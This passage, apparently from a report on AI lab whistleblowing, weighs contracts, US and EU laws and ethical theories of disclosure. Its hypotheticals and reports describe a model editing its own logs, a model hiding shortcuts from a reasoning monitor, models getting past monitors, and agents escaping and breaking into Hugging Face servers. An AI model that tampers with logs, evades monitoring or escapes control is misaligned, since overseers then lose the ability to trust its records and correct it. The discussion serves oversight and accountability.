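None of these would suit the researcher who found the edited logs. She has three weeks before the release, and she would struggle to collect hundreds of signatures by then for a letter about one permission. If she resigned and wrote an essay, she would lose access to the model when someone needed to repeat her test. She could talk to a reporter anonymously, but perhaps only five people at the lab have seen the 12 transcripts, so her managers would have a short list of suspects. She could give a regulator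 all the details, but in three weeks it might only confirm that her letter had arrived.

Public channels work better for broad objections than for specific findings, because broad objections need no confidential evidence and remain relevant after a release. That may be one reason Coxon's and Robinson's warnings are much better known than any specific test result from inside their companies. Researchers with specific findings have the most difficulty telling the public, so the lower profile of those findings doesn't mean that labs rarely ignore them.

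## What do contracts and the law let a researcher disclose?

A researcher who wants to describe a specific test result in public has usually signed an agreement that forbids it. Whether the company can enforce that agreement depends on what she reports, where she works and, above all, whom she tells. Contracts also vary too much for a general account to cover, so anyone facing this choice needs a lawyer's advice.

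### What employees sign

An AI lab's employment contract normally includes a confidentiality clause covering test results, internal memos and release plans. The duty of confidentiality usually continues after the employee leaves. Trade secret law also applies, whatever the contract says. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The design of GPT-6 Astra would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a finding such as 12 edited logs in 200 runs would.

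The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't help a researcher who suspects a danger but no violation.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts opinions as well as secrets. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality clause can still call the company careless if she relies on published information, but not if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

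### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after working on governance and forecasting for two years. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. The agreement barred those who signed from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

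Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI later, though he had no specific disclosure in mind. On May 11 he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He still had to honour the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

The secrecy clause barred people who signed these agreements from talking about them, which helps explain why outsiders hadn't heard of them. AIWI says the threat to equity appears to date from 2017, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

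On May 17, Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that the company wouldn't cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision for taking back equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about it and approved it.

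Publicity worked unusually fast here because the agreements were on paper, so readers didn't have to weigh technical evidence, and because OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a product. But OpenAI changed its contracts voluntarily. As Lawfare observed in a passage that AIWI quotes, the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms didn't change, and another lab could still propose them.

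Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and wouldn't enforce the old ones. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements can't block whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had published no such assurance.

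### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI whistleblowers took their objections to the company's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024. Their complaint argued that the agreements broke the law by keeping employees from warning regulators. The Washington Post reported that, according to the complaint, staff had to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities and give up any right to a whistleblower's reward.

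An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. The complaint could succeed even if all the employees' fears about AI were mistaken, because the alleged violation was in the contracts. Five senators wrote to Altman about it, but the SEC hasn't announced any action, so the allegations remain unproven.

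### California's SB 53

The 2024 disputes also influenced legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. That January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the open question is whether its models used enough computing for it to qualify.

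The law's main whistleblowing section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who makes certain reports. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who found the edited logs probably qualifies because her job is testing models, but a billing engineer who happens to see the same transcripts probably doesn't. LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide who else is included. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, though labs often hire them to test models.

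The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of these things:

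- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude some serious dangers. LawAI points out that the definition could leave out a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. It could also leave out a cyberattack of any size if a person directs it.

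The edited logs come close to being a critical safety incident, another of the law's categories. This category includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The finding might meet the first condition, since nobody designed the 200 programming tasks to provoke tampering, but twelve edited logs alone would hardly show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

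SB 53 protects these reports only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The public isn't on the list, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". Even members of Congress may not count as a federal authority, according to LawAI.

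An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53 made this protection much more useful by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only covered employees can rely on SB 53 when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that all employees now have protection from retaliation, but this is true only for reports of violations.

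Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. A warning sent this way should reach the board without intermediate readers shortening it first, but if a release is three weeks away, the quarterly update could easily come too late.

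LawAI points out that a covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports only a hunch and the company identifies her and retaliates, she may have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company to try to identify her.

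### Proving retaliation in California

SB 53 helps employees most once a dispute reaches court. Suppose a lab fires a covered employee two weeks after she reports a danger, and says it fired her for opening a confidential file. She must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway, for example by showing that it had fired others who opened such files. As under NASA's usual rule, the side with more power and better records carries the heavier burden. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would scare other employees.

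However, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit is the more serious threat, since an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute in which the burden of proof would matter. In January 2026, OpenAI fired the safety executive who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. But a chatbot's danger to children isn't one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, so to rely on California's whistleblower laws, she would probably have to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed to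 be illegal.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the Act on the same day.

The Directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees and former staff, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an inadequate monitoring system might breach this broad duty. In California, the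 researcher would have to find a narrower rule or show a catastrophic danger. It is still uncertain how far the AI Act's duty extends, because enforcement began only recently.

The AI Office accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the office also runs complaint forms that require a name and contact details, so people who want to stay anonymous need to use the whistleblower tool instead.

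Unlike SB 53, the Directive can protect someone who goes public. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- She has reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit. The limit is normally three months, or six in exceptional cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
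- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

She must also have reasonable grounds to think that what she reveals is necessary to expose the breach. Publishing transcripts of the edited logs might pass this test, but publishing the model's full design alongside them probably wouldn't.

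The AI Office will accept a report from a researcher in San Francisco, since she has a professional connection to the company. But the protection against retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries, and she may not be able to rely on those laws against an American employer that fires her in California.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This brings its US staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids retaliation against employees of listed companies who report conduct they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a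 supervisor, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. US employees of Google DeepMind already had this protection because Alphabet is listed, and OpenAI's would gain it if their company listed.

The researcher with the edited logs couldn't rely on this law just because her company was listed, since a dangerous model isn't fraud. But if the company told investors that its models can't alter their own logs, and its executives knew about her memo, she could report that it was misleading its shareholders. She would have a reasonable case if the false statement mattered to investors, which is more plausible after a summer in which escaped agents led labs to pause training.

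The SEC has shown some interest in false claims about AI. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions two investment advisers who settled charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Exaggerating a model's safety would be a newer kind of case. The SEC can also pay rewards to people who report securities violations. The Dodd-Frank Act gives stronger remedies for retaliation, but only to people who have reported to the SEC.

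A listing also makes the kind of threat OpenAI made in 2024 much weaker, because employees who hold shares outright can then sell them without the company's help. This will take a while at Anthropic. Ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days, possibly until May 2027.

### The federal bill and other state laws

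In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal a model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if that failure is legal. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, and someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. It would also prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements or forced arbitration to override these rights.

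The bill wouldn't protect a conversation with a journalist, and it isn't law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Until then, protection depends partly on the state in which a researcher works. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of conduct that is legal but seriously endangers even one person. This older law may be more useful to a researcher at a lab's New York office than any law written specifically for AI.

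Congress could also weaken the state rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a bipartisan House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its sponsor hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December. It isn't clear what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower section, or to the protection employees now get for reporting a violation of SB 53.

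### Dangerous but legal

Protection under most of these laws depends on whether the company broke a rule and whether the employee told an authority, but many researchers are worried about legal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues note that whistleblower laws didn't help the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the June 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet". A lab usually breaks no law by cutting its testing time from four weeks to four days, giving a safety team less computing power than it expected, or racing a rival.

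There is a reasonable case for protecting only reports of illegal conduct, because that gives a court something definite to decide and stops every disagreement about a launch date from turning into a lawsuit. But this test works badly when legislators are years behind the technology. New York's law and Grassley's bill suggest a compromise, since both would still require the employee to identify a specific danger.

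The limit on who can receive a disclosure matters just as much. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quoted Representative Greg Casar using the word "whistleblowers". But SB 53 wouldn't have protected them for giving confidential information to an outside safety group, which they deny doing, because such a group isn't an authority. It could protect their earlier warnings to managers and executives if those warnings described a catastrophic danger or a violation. Constantin reported that Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could cover conversations that the law doesn't protect.

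### One memo, four recipients

The engineer in the invented lab found that a new model admits to its shortcuts in 40% of cases, down from 85%, so a monitor that reads its reasoning will miss more misbehaviour. Suppose the lab is a large frontier developer that isn't publicly traded, and she is a covered employee working in San Francisco. A colleague in the Dublin office has the same memo. Neither has permission to share it outside the company.

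| Recipient | Likely protection in California | Likely protection in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger or a broken law | Yes, if he has reasonable grounds to believe the lab breached the AI Act |
| Regulator | Yes, on the same test | Yes, on the same test |
| Outside evaluator | None from SB 53 | Probably none, unless the lab has appointed the evaluator to receive such reports |
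| Journalist | None from SB 53 | Only if he meets a condition for going public |

The engineer would have trouble showing a catastrophic danger. For a drop in monitorability to contribute to 50 deaths, the model would have to be capable of causing them, attempt something that did, and get past the monitor and every other safeguard. Her test covers only the monitor. She would do better to look for a broken rule. If the lab promised in its published framework to test monitorability before each release and then skipped the test, she or any other employee can report a violation. Citing that promise in her memo, even briefly, may protect her better than describing the danger at length.

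A protected report can still achieve nothing. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the Dublin colleague reports to the AI Office three weeks before the release and waits the normal three months for a response, the model will have been on sale for about ten weeks by the time he gets one.

If the lab allowed it in writing, either of them could talk freely to an evaluator without needing a whistleblower law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 gave evaluators no protection from retaliation, so an evaluator that passed the engineer's finding to the state could lose its access to the lab's models.

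If the engineer gives the memo to a journalist, the lab can fire her and perhaps sue her, even if everything in it is true. Other legal claims might help her, but she couldn't count on them. The Dublin colleague could argue that the danger is imminent, but that would be difficult if the lab plans to sell access to the model through its own servers, because it could withdraw the model after the first sign of trouble. He would have a stronger argument if the lab were about to publish the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), because nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them.

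## When is going public justified?

A researcher who knows her legal position still has to decide whether she ought to go public. An employee who gives a memo to a journalist may break her contract, lose her job and still have done the right thing, and the law can protect a disclosure that does more harm than good. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organisation, reports to a supervisory authority and disclosures to the public through the media, and notes that public disclosures raise the most ethical questions. Giving a company secret to the press breaks the researcher's promise to keep it, and publication cannot be undone.

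### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, a business ethicist, gave the best-known account of what can outweigh such a promise. He developed it in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. As Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, sets them out, three conditions make it permissible for employees of large companies to go public about an unsafe product:

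1. The harm from the product is serious and considerable.
2. The employees have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Employees have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
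5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The last two conditions protect employees from an unreasonable demand. Going public can end a career, and it would be unfair to blame an employee for refusing that risk if nobody would have believed her or if going public would have changed nothing.

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives a broader version of the harm condition, which covers harm from a company's policies as well as its products, and harm to innocent bystanders as well as users. This version suits AI better because it covers cases like Hugging Face's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of unreleased models, so Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a user.

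Suppose the researcher who found 12 edited logs in 200 runs has asked her lab to remove the model's permission to change its logs, and the lab has refused. An edited log hurts nobody by itself, but it becomes dangerous if the model later hides a serious failure from people who rely on the logs. She might put the chance of that at a few percent. De George wrote of harm that a product "will" do. Taken literally, that wording would have ruled out a public warning before the Challenger launch, because later estimates put the risk at about 13%.

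It seems more reasonable to weigh the harm by its probability, so that a 5% chance of 100 deaths counts about as much as five certain ones. But this can justify going public over speculative risks. A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people would count as 8,000 deaths, and almost anyone can imagine a scenario with those odds. The researcher therefore needs evidence for the probability as well as for the size of the harm.

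Following De George's rule about internal channels can take longer than the time left before release. If her manager takes a week to answer, the release committee takes another, and the board doesn't meet for two months, customers will be using the model before she has exhausted those channels. The rule still serves a good purpose because it gives people who know more than she does a chance to correct her. For example, someone might rerun the test without the instruction to "leave the workspace clean" and find no edits. A fairer version would require her to use only the channels where she could realistically get an answer before the harm occurs.

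Her evidence probably isn't strong enough to oblige her to go public. The transcripts would convince an impartial engineer that the model edits its logs, but not that the lab is wrong to release it. They also belong to the company, so copying them to prove her case might be the breach that gets her fired.

On De George's account, then, she has no duty to go public, though she may be free to if the danger is serious and the lab's channels have failed her. This leaves a gap, because he requires convincing evidence only for a duty. An employee could apparently make a grave accusation on thin evidence, as long as the danger turned out to be real. *A justification of whistleblowing*, a 2017 article by Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro, argues for a stricter test, in which any justified disclosure must be informative, truthful, supported by evidence and made with a proper intent. The researcher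 could meet this test by reporting both the 12 cases in 200 and the unusual instruction, but she would fail it if she told a reporter that the lab's new model lies to its makers and didn't mention the instruction.

The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* offers another test, for professionals deciding whether to break a client's confidence. The threat must be major, credible, clear and so close that there is little or no time to look for another solution. The edited logs are credible evidence of a problem, but the threat they point to is neither clear nor obviously close.

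### Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's approach has the wrong starting point. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that real cases of whistleblowing include so many exceptions to the standard theory that they overwhelm it. People ordinarily have a duty to save strangers from harm only when doing so requires little sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Many reveal a fraud or a cover-up when there is no physical injury left to prevent. Whistleblowers also rarely prevent the harm that worried them.

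Davis tested his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, who testified before the Presidential Commission after the Challenger accident and read aloud the memo he had written in July 1985. His testimony could not save the seven people who had died, but most of us would still say he was right to testify.

Davis's explanation is that whistleblowers are usually involved in the activity they reveal. He derives their obligation "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*). Roughly, he holds that an employee must speak publicly if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. This fits Boisjoly fairly well. He had worked on the seals, and if he believed that Thiokol was giving investigators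 a misleading account, his silence would have helped it do so.

De George's defenders can answer that Boisjoly's testimony might have protected the crews of later flights. They can also point out that De George never made success a condition of permission, so a disclosure can be permissible even if it fails. These replies deal with the Boisjoly case, but they don't help much with cases where employees reveal a past wrong that threatens nobody.

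Under Davis's theory, the researcher with the edited logs needs more than evidence of danger to justify going public, because a lab that reads her memo and honestly judges the risk small hasn't clearly done anything wrong. But if the lab tells customers they can rely on the model's logs and cites her evaluation as proof, her work would support a claim she knows is false, and under the theory she would probably have a duty to correct it. Safety researchers are at unusual risk of this kind of complicity because companies cite their work as a reason to trust a product.

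The theory gives a strange result for people who aren't involved. A billing engineer who happened to see proof that a release would kill hundreds of people would have no duty to come forward, because her work contributes nothing to the release. *Confidentiality and its limits* discusses a similar real case. Ronald Haeberle, a US Army photographer, documented the My Lai massacre of Vietnamese civilians in March 1968 but didn't release his pictures until November 1969. The chapter notes that many people think he had a duty to come forward sooner, but finds strong reason to say he had none, because he wasn't a professional with a special duty to the public. It seems hard to accept that the power to stop further killings created no duty.

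According to CIO Wiki, Davis's account also covers only people who still work for the firm. If so, a researcher could escape her duty by resigning quietly, and anything she said publicly after leaving wouldn't count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli's definition, which includes former members, seems better suited to AI labs, where people often speak out as they leave.

### Reporting as part of the job

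De George and Davis both treat disclosure as an individual's response to an unusual situation. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola contrast the "Extrema Ratio" family of theories, which treats disclosure as an extraordinary act of conscience, with a "Deontic" view, which treats reporting wrongdoing as an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. On the Deontic view, people who hold positions in an institution must be ready to answer to one another for how they use those positions. Ceva and Bocchiola developed this idea in a book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, and argued in a later article, *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021), that an institution's own members should have the main responsibility for overseeing it.

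This view handles uncertainty better than the other two. The researcher can report the edited logs on the first day, with 12 cases, because they raise a question that someone in charge ought to answer. She doesn't need to show that the edited logs will kill anyone or that her lab has done wrong.

The paper suggests using both views together. One way is to treat internal reporting as a routine duty and public disclosure as the remedy when nobody will answer. It would then matter why a memo failed. Executives who reply that they accept the risk, and explain why, have answered the researcher even if they are mistaken. If nobody replies, or if the safety team and the engineers each leave the fix to the other, the lab has failed to account for itself, and the researcher has a better case for going public.

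But a company can be open about an appalling decision. If executives replied that they accepted a 10% chance of killing 50 people because a competitor was about to launch, she could not fault their openness. She would need a theory about harm, such as De George's, to condemn the decision.

*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises a related theory by Ceva and Ferretti, arguing that disclosure should remain a last resort instead of becoming a common way to hold people accountable, and that members of a hierarchy with more power to resist a bad practice are more responsible for it. The executive who approved the release would then bear more blame for silence than the researcher who tested the model. Ceva and Ferretti were also writing about public institutions, and it is less obvious whom the staff of a private AI lab must answer to.

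### Does going public prevent harm?

De George requires strong evidence that publicity will work, and this is the easiest of his conditions to compare with the facts. *Whistleblowing*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, notes that whistleblowing presupposes someone with suitable authority who will see why the disclosure matters and respond. For many AI dangers, it isn't clear that any such person exists.

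The best-known data come from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than auditors or the securities regulator did, so insiders can be effective. But 82% of the employees the researchers could name said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly altered.

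The study can't show how often disclosure works, because every fraud in it came to light. If 1,000 employees had tried to expose a fraud and only 50 had succeeded, the sample would include only those 50. The 82% figure is based on the employees' own allegations, and it leaves out those who stayed anonymous, some of whom may have escaped punishment for that reason. It also describes people in major scandals, so it is weak evidence about the risk of sending a memo to a manager.

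Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*. They found that the circumstances of a report predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. The factors they examined were also more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they actually did. A survey asking lab researchers whether they would report a danger may therefore be a poor guide to how many will. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran did not measure whether disclosures prevented harm.

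Fraud is an imperfect comparison. It breaks a law, leaves financial records and has victims who can sue, while a researcher with an uncertain safety finding may have none of these to rely on. But much of the damage from a fraud has already happened when someone exposes it, while a warning about an unreleased model could still prevent all the damage the model might cause.

The Pinto case shows how hard it is to predict whether going public will succeed. *Confidentiality and its limits* reports that someone leaked internal Ford documents to the press in 1977 and that Ford recalled the car in 1978. The leak may well have helped, but the leaker could hardly have had strong evidence beforehand that it would. Taken strictly, De George's condition means that almost nobody ever has a duty to go public. A more sensible rule would require a lower chance of success the greater the danger and the less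 the employee stands to lose. A researcher with savings and three job offers would then have less excuse for silence than a colleague whose visa depends on her job.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed rules for companies in an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to NBC4 Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'*, they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

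- not to make or enforce non-disparagement agreements
- to create an anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and others
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after internal processes have failed

The last principle resembles De George's rule about exhausting internal channels. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but argued that they should remain free to go public if not. This puts some of the burden on the company, which has to provide such a process before it can object that an employee didn't use it.

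The principle leaves open who decides whether a process has failed. A company will rarely agree that its own process failed, and a researcher who lost an argument may be too quick to conclude that it did. A fixed deadline for a written answer would settle some of these disputes, but not those where the company answers on time and the researcher finds the answer unconvincing.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signers for offering few details and not connecting their general fears to particular products and decisions. It also acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from saying more. The criticism would be stronger if the letter had accused OpenAI of a specific danger, but the letter's main purpose was to change the rules. For that, the signers only needed to show that the existing agreements could stop a serious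 warning.

### Speaking publicly or pressing the case inside

A researcher can also state an opinion without revealing secrets. In 2025, safety researchers debated on a web forum whether lab employees should say publicly that they would prefer every company, including their own, to stop.

Those in favour argued that admitting AI is risky is very different from asking the world to halt it. They said that if researchers believe AI should be halted but say only that it is risky, politicians will assume the experts have things under control. One participant thought that a dozen respected people at a single lab could make the case for a halt acceptable to their colleagues. He added that researchers should consider leaving and saying why if their employer forbids even a passing remark of this kind.

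A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that public statements were a poor way to change a lab. Most safety researchers have no public profile, and executives dealing with bad headlines may see those who speak out as troublemakers and listen to them less. He recommended internal memos and open argument in company channels. He also warned against reading too much into a strict media policy, because the people who approve interviews aren't the ones who decide how to train a model.

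A former OpenAI researcher had once agreed with him but changed his mind. He recalled being afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job, and thought that people who rely on internal influence can reinforce the taboo against speaking out. He suggested looking for statements so reasonable that a company would clearly be wrong to fire someone for making them.

Later events support parts of both positions. The Google DeepMind researcher had doubted that even 50 lab employees would call for everyone to stop. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow AI development. This is a weaker demand than stopping, but the petition suggests that open dissent had become much more acceptable. However, the summer's break-ins may have changed more minds than any colleague's example.

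De George's conditions seem too strict for statements like these. Someone who says she thinks AI development should stop isn't breaking a promise of confidentiality, so she shouldn't have to go to the board first. She mainly owes her audience honesty, including about how uncertain she is. Whether she should speak publicly or work internally depends largely on her position. A well-known researcher can influence the public debate, while an unknown one with access to the release committee may achieve more with a memo.

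### Twenty people with the same secret

Some information is dangerous in itself, such as a method for making a model help with a biological weapon. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem this creates when any member of a group can act alone. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting, even if everyone means well.

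Suppose that 20 insiders know the method, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If publication needed the support of three of the 20 insiders, the chance of wrongful publication would fall from 64% to about 7.5%. Like the calculation for the four reviewers of a release, this one assumes that people make mistakes independently. If the insiders tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes is lower than 64%.

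Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position lean towards what the group would decide, for example by discussing the matter first or asking why nobody else has acted. That is good advice when colleagues are free to speak, but if 19 people have stayed silent because they fear for their jobs, their silence is poor evidence that publication would be harmful.

Requiring several people to agree can also block a justified warning. If fear leaves each of the 20 with only a 5% chance of disclosing a danger the public ought to know about, requiring three to agree cuts the chance of a disclosure from 64% to 7.5%.

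People may also wait for one another. In a model called the volunteer's dilemma, each of *n* people gains *b* if anyone speaks, and whoever speaks pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Someone who knew the secret alone would speak. In a group, each person is indifferent between speaking and waiting when

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *q* is the chance that any one of them stays silent. It follows that nobody speaks with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If the cost is half the benefit, that is 25% for two people and about 48% for 20. Adding more witnesses makes silence more likely, even though each of them would have spoken alone.

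### Revealing a danger without revealing the method

These two problems are easier to manage if the researcher separates the fact that a risk exists from the instructions for causing harm.

| Danger | Enough to show that it exists | Detail that could help someone cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen | Independent biologists confirmed that its answers were accurate | The prompts and the answers |
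| A model can get past its monitor | It succeeded in 30 of 200 tests | The technique that fooled the monitor |
| Thieves could steal a model's weights | The lab has known of a serious weakness for six months | The server and the way in |

The case for secrecy is much weaker for a report that a risk exists than for working instructions for causing harm. If a researcher reports a risk wrongly, the lab can publish its own evidence to correct the error, but nobody can take back the instructions once they are released.

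A public warning that leaves out the details can still do harm, because news that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared this when The Information reported on Astra's design. A warning without details is also harder to believe, and NASA's managers rejected Boisjoly's partly because he couldn't quantify the risk. A researcher can sometimes get around this by giving the details in confidence to a regulator with the expertise to check them, and telling the public only what the regulator has confirmed.

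Similarly, computer security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. The deadline stops the maker from using secrecy to postpone the repair forever. This works because most software flaws can be repaired. If the danger comes from a general ability of an AI model, instructions for exploiting it may be just as harmful after 90 days, and the researcher should keep them out of the public version permanently.

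The edited logs contain almost nothing that a reader could use to hurt anyone. The fact that a model changed its logs in 12 of 200 runs is not dangerous to publish, so the lab would have to justify keeping it secret on other grounds, such as its commercial interests or the trust between colleagues.

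## Which internal procedures make a warning harder to ignore?

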